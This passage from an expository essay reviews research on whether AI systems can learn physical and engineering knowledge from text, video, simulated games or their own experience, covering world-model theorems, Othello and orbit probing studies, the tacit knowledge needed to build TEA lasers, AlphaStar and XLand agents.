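Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described the objects in words and gave the model four worked examples. One feature was important in some of the examples, and a second feature was important in the others. The model could then find the answer when the third feature was the important one, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do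 with a carefully chosen prompt.

These were very favourable conditions. The records came from an expert that made almost no mistakes, there were more of them than the agents could use, and the list of variables and possible actions was fixed in advance. Lampinen and colleagues expected that training through action would usually give more reliable strategies. Published science is a poorer record than their expert's, because scientists leave out many failed attempts. In a new field, nobody supplies the list of variables. Yudkowsky thought that inventing nanotechnology would require, among other abilities, finding new ways to represent a problem, which this experiment did not test.

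### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned to predict that environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses of the term "world model" that range from video generators to learned simulators, but Richens and colleagues define it as an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

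The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the whole state, the rules never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as fetching a tool and then tightening a bolt, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. If n is more than 1, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

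√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an action that works half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have accurate information about what its actions do, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large compared with their probability.

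The proof extracts this information from the agent's choices. For example, a switch might start a motor only some of the time. The agent can aim for the motor to start at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or more than 30 times. We then raise that number until the agent changes its choice. If that happens at about 60, we can infer from its behaviour that the switch works about 60% of the time. An agent without that information would choose wrongly too often to meet the assumed standard.

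The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues constructed one that always makes the best choice for the next step but whose behaviour contains no information about the probabilities. For the agents it does cover, the theorem shows that their behaviour contains this information, but not that they use their world models to plan. The proof does not cover agents that see only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, studies those agents.

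For the argument about text and action, the most important gap is that the theorem applies however the agent was trained, so it could have acquired its world model by acting, imitating or reading. In the experiment that accompanies the proof, Richens and colleagues used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and their agent learned from records of actions chosen at random. With longer records, the agent could reach more distant goals and the world model they extracted from it became more accurate, although the agent still failed completely at some goals. Because the actions were random, like the coin toss in the furnace test, the agent could learn from the records what each action causes without having chosen any of the actions.

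The theorem also covers only one environment at a time. A strong StarCraft player must contain a good model of StarCraft, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a model of chemical bonds. It also doesn't establish whether a text-only language model contains a model of the physical world, because predicting text is not the same as reaching goals in that world. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent which keeps succeeding when its environment changes must also know what causes what. A designer of new machines needs this causal knowledge. A buyer can use the additive as a sign of a strong part from the old factory, but an engineer planning a new factory has to know that the additive does nothing.

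### Whether human records set a limit

David Silver led the work on DeepMind's game-playing agents AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't produce superhuman ability in important fields. They say developers have used up most of the high-quality text, or soon will. More fundamentally, new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people understand, so existing human data can't contain them.

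Silver and Sutton add that a system which imitates human thinking inherits its mistakes. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on data from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by making predictions and checking them against the world, and they expect AI will need to do the same. They also object to training in which human experts rate a system's proposals without trying them out, because the system then can't discover ideas the experts don't appreciate. An agent looking for a stronger material should be scored on a measurement of strength, which could come from a simulator.

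Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also concede that game-playing agents, which mastered closed problems with exact scores, "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in the real world. They propose combining the breadth that models get from human data with these agents' ability to discover things for themselves.

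The argument that records limit what an AI can learn is strongest when the AI copies people's conclusions. But records also contain measurements, which can contradict what the people who made them believe. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 without any new observations of Mercury. Published work can also contain the parts of a discovery that nobody has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described fish oil's effects on the blood, and that another, which hardly ever cited the first, described blood problems in Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support.

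Both cases show that a body of text can imply more than any of its writers knew, though both ideas still had to be tested, and neither case shows that a language model could do the same. The limit that Silver and Sutton describe comes from imitation, and a system that reasons about what it has read may go further before it needs an experiment.

Learning from experience is hard to start. *ERA* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to a small model pretrained on text and images, using tasks for embodied agents, and the model scored 0 on all of them. If every attempt scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. Performance rose substantially when the model first learned from recorded sequences of actions. AlphaProof also began with human proofs. Getting started would be especially hard in nanotechnology, because a system that placed atoms at random would practically never make a bearing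 that turned.

AlphaZero needed no human games, but it had the exact rules of chess and Go, and even a game of random moves ends in a result it can learn from. Silver has since founded a company to pursue the idea more generally. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company will train systems without pretraining or human data. Sequoia is an investor, and its hopes are not evidence that the method will work outside games.

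There is better evidence that experience adds something to what a model has learned from people. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) compared ways of preparing language models for reinforcement learning on three benchmarks, including online shopping and simulated household tasks. Some models had only imitated experts, while others had also tried their own actions and learned from what happened, without receiving any score. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the models that had only imitated rarely did as well as the others. This fits Silver and Sutton's view that a system's own actions teach it things that good examples leave out, though all of these models had started from human text.

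### What people leave out of their writing

Some knowledge may be missing from text or hard to learn from it. Carly Kontra and colleagues (2015) studied how students learn about angular momentum, the quantity that makes a spinning wheel resist being tilted. According to *Immersive VR and Education*, they randomly assigned some students to hold spinning bicycle wheels by the axle and others to watch. The students who held the wheels learned more. Brain scans showed that students with more activity in areas that control and sense movement did better on the test.

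Random assignment makes this good evidence that handling the wheels helped. But both groups saw the wheels, so the experiment did not compare experience with reading. It also doesn't show that handling is necessary, since physicists can state and apply the law of angular momentum without it. Human brains have areas for movement that can support this kind of learning. A text-only model has nothing equivalent, but it might make up for the lack of touch by reading thousands of worked problems, which no student would do. The result is a reason to try training embodied agents on physics, but weak evidence about what a text-only model can't learn.

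The sociologist Harry Collins found a more serious gap when he studied the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. It was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built one could build the simplest version in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried and a good deal had already been written. The successful laboratories had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between laboratories.

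Part of the reason was secrecy. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done something but never tells others enough to do it themselves. Scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer what the visitors had failed to ask. But the builders also did not know everything that mattered. One of them realised, only because of his earlier experience, that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people had thought insignificant. A British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

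Sometimes the written information was misleading. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. A third had filed its electrodes roughly into shape, and an American group had used pieces of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. A reader who trusted the documents would have thought the precision was necessary, and someone had to build a laser with rougher electrodes to show that it wasn't.

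Collins concluded more broadly that all knowledge depends partly on unwritten rules that may be impossible to state. His example was the symbol x in algebra. People know when two x's stand for the same thing, but nobody could write out all the rules they follow, and he thought a list of every past use of x would be no guide to future ones. Language models are evidence against the last claim, because they learn from something very like that list and can use x correctly in new equations. Rules that nobody has stated can still be learned from text if people follow them in writing. But if nobody mentions the inductance of an electrical transformer, the text contains no evidence of it.

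*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a second case. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating after it is set in motion, and for about twenty years laboratories in the West could not match their result. Part of the skill lay in supporting the crystal so that it lost almost no energy. Collins thought that missing tacit knowledge explained only part of the failure. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial discussing the sapphire dispute, calls the significance of such knowledge moot.

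Fuller records would help machines learn such knowledge only where people could have written it down but didn't. Collins mentions a later article on the laser with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was using it to build its own laser, but its members still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. A model trained on laboratory notebooks, repair logs and records of failed attempts would have more information than Collins's physicists had, but it wouldn't learn about causes that nobody had noticed.

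The laser study also gives little support for training in games or robot bodies. The physicists who failed had hands and eyes, and many had years of experience with similar equipment, but they lacked contact with this particular device or with someone who had made it work. An agent that had practised stacking bricks would presumably do no better. The study also did not test whether people could design a laser from written sources, because the laboratories already had the design and had trouble building it.

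People who wanted to build a TEA laser could visit a laboratory that had one and learn skills that were never written down. Nobody has built a diamond-like molecular bearing, so nobody has such skills to pass on. Whoever builds the first one, whether people or machines, will have to find out by trial which details matter.

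## What models trained on text know about the physical world

A reader can learn about causes from published records if somebody has run the right experiments and written them up, but a neural network may not learn everything those records contain. The closest studies of how much networks learn use records far simpler than engineering texts, such as lists of moves in a board game or tables of planetary positions. Researchers know exactly what process produced these records, so they can check whether a network has learned it.

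### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps, so a single move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the moves alone. They wrote each game as a list of squares, such as D3, C5, F6, and the network learned to predict the next entry, as a language model predicts the next token. They did not give it the rules or a description of the board.

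The network learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. It might have done this by tracking the discs, or by using rough rules about which moves tend to follow which. To find out, Li and colleagues trained a *probe*, a second, much smaller program, to work out from the network's internal numbers whether a given square is empty, black or white. As the network reads each move, each of its eight layers produces a list of 512 numbers, and the probe takes one of these lists as its input. The researchers replay the game to get the correct answers for training. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. It does this three times with different weights, once for each possible state of the square, and picks the state with the highest total. If the probe works on new games, and works much better than it does on an untrained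 network, then the trained network's numbers contain information about the board.

Li and colleagues could recover the board in this way, but only with a more complicated probe than the linear one. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that a linear probe works well if it is trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The network mainly recorded that, rather than whether the disc was black or white. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, because the network may hold it in a form nobody has thought to look for.

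A successful probe has the opposite weakness, since it can find information the network never uses. Li and colleagues checked for this by changing the internal numbers until the probe gave a different board. The network's predictions shifted to moves legal on the altered board, so it was using the information. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They linked the models' internal numbers to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

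Othello shows that a network can reconstruct something it has never observed by using a written record of its effects. But Othello is a very favourable case, because the moves determine the board completely, while a report on an engine leaves out nearly everything about its state.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts well can also apply what it has learned to a new task. Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

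F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers many things that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as tides and cannonballs.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of 1,000 positions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It could then predict orbits in solar systems that were not in its training data. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that the planet had not moved.

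They then *fine-tuned* the network (trained it further on a small set of examples) to predict the force on a planet instead of the planet's next position. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the positions and had the network predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although a network that had already learned something like Newton's law should need very few examples to do this.

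To find out what rule the network was following, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on thousands more solar systems and collected its answers for others. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit these answers, combining the masses and the distance through operations such as multiplication, sines and exponentials. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), the force does not depend on distance.

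As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. The same formula search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The examples were therefore sufficient for a method that was given the relevant quantities.

The control had a considerable advantage. In these simulations a planet's mass has no effect on its path, so nobody could work out the mass, or the force that depends on it, from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, enough to determine the unknown mass. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. This time the search gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance, though not as the inverse square.

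It is debatable whether a good predictor should have found the force at all. Newton also knew how things fall on Earth, and he was looking for one law to cover both falling and orbits. The network was trained only to predict positions, and ellipses are enough for that. Vafa and colleagues point out that another group recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data in 2023, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. The orbits do contain the information, but predicting them didn't require the general-purpose network to extract it in that form.

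Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello, and the results make the earlier findings less impressive. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board and fine-tuned networks on 100 labelled lists of moves. A network that represents the board should give the same label to different lists that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. The trained network also tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. It had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which doesn't require much of the other information about the board.

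But its training did help. When the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to say which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. A network can learn a lot about a system that helps it with new tasks, without learning anything like a complete model that it can apply to all of them.

None of these networks was trained on English text, so Vafa and colleagues also tested language models, whose training text must state Newton's law many thousands of times. They used three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the size of the force at 10 of them, but did not tell it that those 10 numbers were forces.

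One prompt gives a value of 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵ at the point (−26.06, −7.01) and 2.9093 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each value by the squared distance from the sun, x² + y², gives about 0.0212 both times, as Newton's law requires. A physicist who suspected a force could check this on the other eight values and then fill in the remaining 440 by division, but the models' answers were mostly poor.

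This was a small experiment with five solar systems and one style of prompt, and all three models have successors. Any of the models could have stated the law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied to unlabelled numbers. An engineer looking at measurements from a machine that nobody has built before is in much the same position, because the data don't come labelled with the physics that explains them.

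### Which texts prepare a model to see

Language models also learn a good deal from text about how things look. Models that have never processed an image can write programs that draw objects and whole scenes. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work in which ordinary vision systems trained on such drawings then worked on real photographs. Han and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of text give language models this ability.

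Researchers trained 105 versions of a language model with 3 billion parameters, typically on 30 billion tokens each, and varied the text. Sixteen of the models were each trained on only one kind of text, such as code, literature or writing about food. The researchers then connected every model to a *vision encoder*, a separate network that turns an image into numbers a language model can process. They trained the connection on a million captioned images, then the combined system on 3.5 million questions and instructions, about 2 million of which involved pictures. All the models received the same images in the same order, so they differed mainly in their original training text.

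Models trained on code, mathematics or academic papers did especially well on tasks such as counting objects and judging positions in space, as did models trained on text about art or food, which contains many descriptions of how things look. When the researchers varied the proportions, a little visual description helped a lot and more added almost nothing, while the benefit of reasoning-heavy text, such as code and mathematics, kept growing until that text made up about 75% of the total. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. More reasoning text still improved results on reasoning-heavy visual tasks when the researchers swapped in two other vision encoders.

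Skills closer to perception, such as reading a chart or the text in a photograph, depended more on the vision encoder and on training with images. When Han and colleagues removed the image questions meant to train perception, scores on these tasks fell the most. Training on text seems to have prepared the models better for reasoning about what was in a picture than for recognising it.

The effects were small. The best mixture in the search averaged 32.7% over 16 visual benchmarks, and the worst averaged 30.7%. In a larger trial, Han and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The model given more reasoning text scored 38.6%, and the one given a mixture chosen to suit language tasks scored 37.3%. The researchers used a single random seed throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point difference is due to chance.

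They also asked the models to explain their answers to visual questions and had another language model grade the explanations. With no code-reasoning text in pretraining, 4.5% of the explanations were logically sound. When pretraining consisted entirely of such text, the share rose to only 9.5%, and the explanations were six times longer.

Han and colleagues connect their results to the idea that text and images both reflect the same world, so a large enough model could recover the world's structure from either. They found some support for this by checking, for a set of captioned pictures, whether the captions a language model treats as similar belong to the pictures a vision model treats as similar. The match generally improved as they added structured text such as code to the language model's training data, but it declined when they trained on nothing else. A model trained only on code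 may learn a lot about structure but lack the words to connect it to things.

Code and mathematics help with spatial questions, which is encouraging for molecular design because a design is largely a matter of geometry. But the pictures were all still images with no moving parts, and none of the questions required a model to work out a force.

### Words for sensation and movement

People also know how things feel and how to handle them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with thousands of people who rated about 4,400 words. Some ratings covered emotion, size or how easy a thing is to imagine. Others covered how much people experience the thing through each sense, or by acting with a particular part of the body. "Flower", for instance, has one rating for smell and another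 for actions of the torso.

Xu and colleagues tested whether four models agreed with people's ratings of words less than people agreed with each other. On seven ratings unrelated to the senses or movement, they found no evidence that the models agreed less in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that ratings of how pleasant a word is by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had a correlation with people's of over 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. For ratings of how much people experience something through the foot or leg, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

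On the visual rating, the correlation rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5, which had trained only on text, to 0.76 for GPT-4, which had also trained on images. Ratings that are closely tied to vision in people improved more, and the strength of that tie explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across ratings. When Xu and colleagues compared two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, the figure was only 26%. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, so images may not explain all of the improvement. But the pattern across ratings is some evidence that images helped, because a model that was simply better overall should have improved on taste and torso as well.

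The poor match on movement could mean that bodily knowledge can't be put into words. Xu and colleagues also suggest that people may simply seldom write about which parts of their bodies they use. Later work suggests that part of the gap is easy to close. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that fine-tuning models on some of the human sensory and movement ratings substantially improved their answers. Those models learned from written numbers, without any physical experience. But a gap also appears with newer models and less familiar tasks. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent difference between people and 21 language models.

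These studies measure how closely a model matches human experience, which is different from knowing how physical objects behave. A model could misjudge how strongly people associate a bolt with the hand and still calculate the load that would shear the bolt. The ratings matter more for an AI system that directs a technician's hands than for one that calculates forces between atoms.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

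People can also learn about things they cannot perceive. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. The participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Except on colour, the blind and sighted groups agreed fairly well, though they differed in the details. For example, both blind and sighted participants judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows, as *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, a later study, notes.

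Colour is easy to put into words, so blind people should have done well on it if they learned about appearance by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that they mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can work out that it has fur without being told. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, argued in reply that the way sighted people talk is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. People rarely mention that a crow is black when everyone can see it.

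Language models are trained on far more language than anyone hears in conversation, including encyclopedias that give the colour of crows, and they can report the colours of common objects. Blind people learn from much more than language, so they are not equivalent to text-only models. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people gestured less often than sighted people to represent animals and large objects, but just as often to represent objects that people can pick up. Their knowledge of such objects comes partly from handling them.

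Chemists reason about molecules in a similar way. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev predicted several properties of an undiscovered element from its place among the known ones, and chemists found the element, gallium, four years later. A model that has read about thousands of molecules could presumably make the same kind of inference about a new one. This inference may go wrong as it did with bears and cows. Knowing what kind of thing something is gives a good general idea of it but may not reveal its exact size. Exact size matters in machines because a shaft that is slightly too wide will not turn in its sleeve.

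### Whether video supplies the laws

Video shows much that writers leave out, such as how a cup tips or how water runs off a table, but a network trained on video does not act on the scene. Meta's *V-JEPA* network learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It predicts a compressed numerical summary of the hidden part instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves.

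Researchers tested V-JEPA with a method from studies of infants. They showed it a possible event and an impossible version of it, such as one in which an object vanishes behind a screen, and checked whether its prediction error was larger for the impossible one. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA could tell such events apart in both real and synthetic videos without extra training, though not equally well under all conditions. Nobody had built into the model the idea that objects continue to exist. But a network can predict that a ball will continue to exist without being able to predict how fast it will fall.

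Video generators, which produce new footage from a prompt, provide more evidence. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), which presents a benchmark, takes a favourable view and mentions that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with convincing gravity and momentum. It is hard to tell what such a clip proves. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, the model may be following the physics of the scene or simply the prompt's statement that the apple falls.

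Visual checks are also coarse. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it obeys, including gravity, which a floating object would violate. A stone dropped on Earth falls 4.9 metres in the first second. A generated stone that fell only three metres would not be floating, and many viewers would see nothing wrong, but an engineer who relied on the video would badly misjudge the forces.

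Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested this more exactly in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained generators on videos of simple simulated objects whose motion followed known equations, so they could measure the errors. The generators did well on speeds and sizes like those in training but failed outside that range, even when the researchers used larger models and more data. The generators seemed to imitate the most similar example they had seen. After training on red balls and blue squares, one turned a blue ball into a blue square.

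*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reaches a similar conclusion about current video generators. They capture regularities that usually go with physical behaviour, such as objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws. The survey leaves open whether watching more video could be enough or whether a system also has to act and see what changes.

The orbit experiment gives a reason to doubt that richer recordings are enough by themselves. Its network received exact positions, with no shadows, camera movement or hidden objects, which is far better data for finding a law of motion than any film. Yet it learned to predict without learning the law. More detail helps when the record lacks the necessary information, as ordinary conversation leaves out the colour of a crow, but it helps less when a network already has the information and predicts in another way.

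Text has an advantage here because somebody has already written down the result, as with the furnace test. A language model can learn F = G m₁m₂/r² from a single sentence, but a network trained only on positions from millions of simulated solar systems did not learn it. Text helps with nanosystems to the extent that they obey known physics, and the basic equations for electrons and atoms were published about a century ago. It doesn't help with the concepts that Yudkowsky thought nobody had invented yet.

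These experiments concern only two of the four parts of engineering skill. The word ratings, animal sorting and picture questions test stored knowledge, which overlaps with knowing mechanisms but includes very little about machines. The Othello, orbit and video experiments test prediction. Of these, the force task and the test with unfamiliar speeds come closest to testing whether a network can predict what an untried design will do, because they go beyond what the networks trained on. The networks did badly on both. No network in these studies had to improve a design after it failed, or get a real object to work.

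## What agents trained in games learned, and whether it carried over

Unlike the networks that learned from Othello moves, orbits and videos, which only had to predict, game-playing agents have to act. If practice at acting builds a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems, that ability should appear in agents that have practised far more than any person could. AlphaStar is a good place to start because DeepMind published a detailed account of how it learned.

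### How AlphaStar learned StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players each begin with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, fighting units and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three "races", which have different units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as an environment for reinforcement learning, reported that standard agents played about as well as a novice, and only in small practice games.

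AlphaStar reached the top league two years later. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how they first trained it to imitate human players. The network learned to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, given everything the player had seen and done so far. This is much like training a language model, with game commands in place of words. They then trained the network further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. After this training by imitation alone, the agent ranked above 84% of the players on the official server.

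Next came reinforcement learning, in which the agent played against other agents and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. New strategies are hard to discover when the score arrives only at the end of a game. An agent that fights well with ground troops but handles aircraft badly will lose more often when it first tries them, so training discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to use them. Vinyals and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the agent close to human play. They penalised it when its choices moved away from those of the imitation network, and in some games they rewarded it for putting up buildings in the order a human player had used.

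Agents that only play against themselves can also cycle through the same strategies without getting better overall. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a shorter account for general readers, compares this to a rock-paper-scissors player that favours rock, then learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. To avoid this, DeepMind trained its agents in a league of current agents and saved copies of earlier ones. The main agents trained to beat all the others, while agents called exploiters trained to find weaknesses in either the current main agents or the league as a whole.

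For about half of a main agent's games, the program picked the opponent from the saved copies. The probability of picking a copy was proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of beating that copy and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the program favours hard opponents. With p = 2, a copy that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25 and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the agent meets the harder copy 25 times as often.

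The league had twelve learning agents, including one main agent for each race. Each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised chips, and by the end the league contained almost 900 saved players. For an earlier version of AlphaStar, *AI and Wargaming* (2020) quotes up to 200 years of play per agent in a 14-day run on 16 chips. At ten minutes a game, 200 years is about ten million games.

DeepMind also limited how AlphaStar could play, so that it would not win through speed alone. The agent saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take up to 22 actions in five seconds. It reacted about a tenth of a second after each observation. It kept some small advantages, such as selecting units anywhere on the map, but a professional player approved the conditions. AlphaStar then played anonymously on the official server and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all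 three races, and its ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players. The final version played only 30 games with each race, against people who did not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games don't measure how it would do against someone who had studied its weaknesses.

The human recordings were essential. In smaller experiments, with one map and one race, the researchers rated different versions of the agent on a scale where 0 is a program that never acts and 418 is the game's easiest built-in opponent. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without human data scored 149, one trained only by imitation scored 936, and one trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that kept it close to human play scored 1,540. More computation might have helped the agent without human data, but DeepMind thought that without prior knowledge there was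 almost no chance of finding successful strategies in such a complex game. AlphaStar is therefore poor evidence that acting can replace learning from records, because it learned to play reasonably well from records before acting made it much better.

### What the game rewards

StarCraft players have to plan far ahead, because money spent on workers brings in more resources later but leaves fewer soldiers to meet an early attack. They also have to act on partial information, for example by guessing from a glimpse of one building what kind of army is coming. Engineers would recognise both abilities, because managing a large engineering project involves similar decisions about budgets and timing.

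But the game has nothing like a material. Its makers designed every unit and fixed its cost, speed and strength, and players only choose which units to build and how to use them. They can't lengthen a tank's barrel, discover that lighter armour bends, or invent a vehicle. Of the four parts of engineering skill, StarCraft mainly trains the use of results to search for better choices, and those choices are limited to ready-made parts.

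Within these rules, AlphaStar found ways to play that people had not. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of the game professionals had explored. This is good evidence against the idea that a system that starts by imitating people can never surpass them. But AlphaStar could test every new idea exactly and with little effort, which an engineer working with molecules can't do.

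DeepMind expected the methods it used to train AlphaStar to work in many other domains. That has held up fairly well, since developers now also train language models with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. But the methods' success doesn't show that the skill in AlphaStar's own network would be useful elsewhere. The network takes in StarCraft units and outputs StarCraft commands, so nobody could give it a chemistry problem without replacing both its inputs and its outputs.

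There seems to be no published result in which AlphaStar's trained network did anything outside StarCraft. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes AlphaStar's ability to handle situations unlike those it trained on as unverified. Within the game, DeepMind trained a separate main agent for each race and did not report whether skill with one would help with another. The lack of a test doesn't rule out transfer, but anyone who expects StarCraft training to produce engineering ability has no example of even a small step toward it.

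### Varying the game

An agent that always plays the same game isn't rewarded for learning anything that would work in a different one. To address this, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team built XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). XLand generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, platforms and simple coloured objects, along with games to play in them. Goals combine basic relations, such as being near a yellow sphere while staying out of another player's sight. During training, the program kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

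The team then tested the agent on generated tasks it had not trained on and on hand-designed games, such as hide and seek and capture the flag. Since some tasks allow much higher scores than others, they compared the agent's score on each task with what their best agents could achieve, and looked at the full range of results instead of relying on an average. The agent did something useful in nearly all the generated tasks. When it had no ready solution, it often moved objects around until their arrangement earned a reward. However, it always had the same simulated body, and the new games used the same kinds of objects and relations as the training games.

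*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, describes AdA, a successor that could learn a new task by experimenting. The team added hidden rules to XLand, so that bringing two objects together might turn them into a third. AdA had several attempts at the same task and remembered the earlier ones. Its parameters stayed fixed, so if its score rose from one attempt to the next, it must have been using what it had just found out. On new tasks it improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people do.

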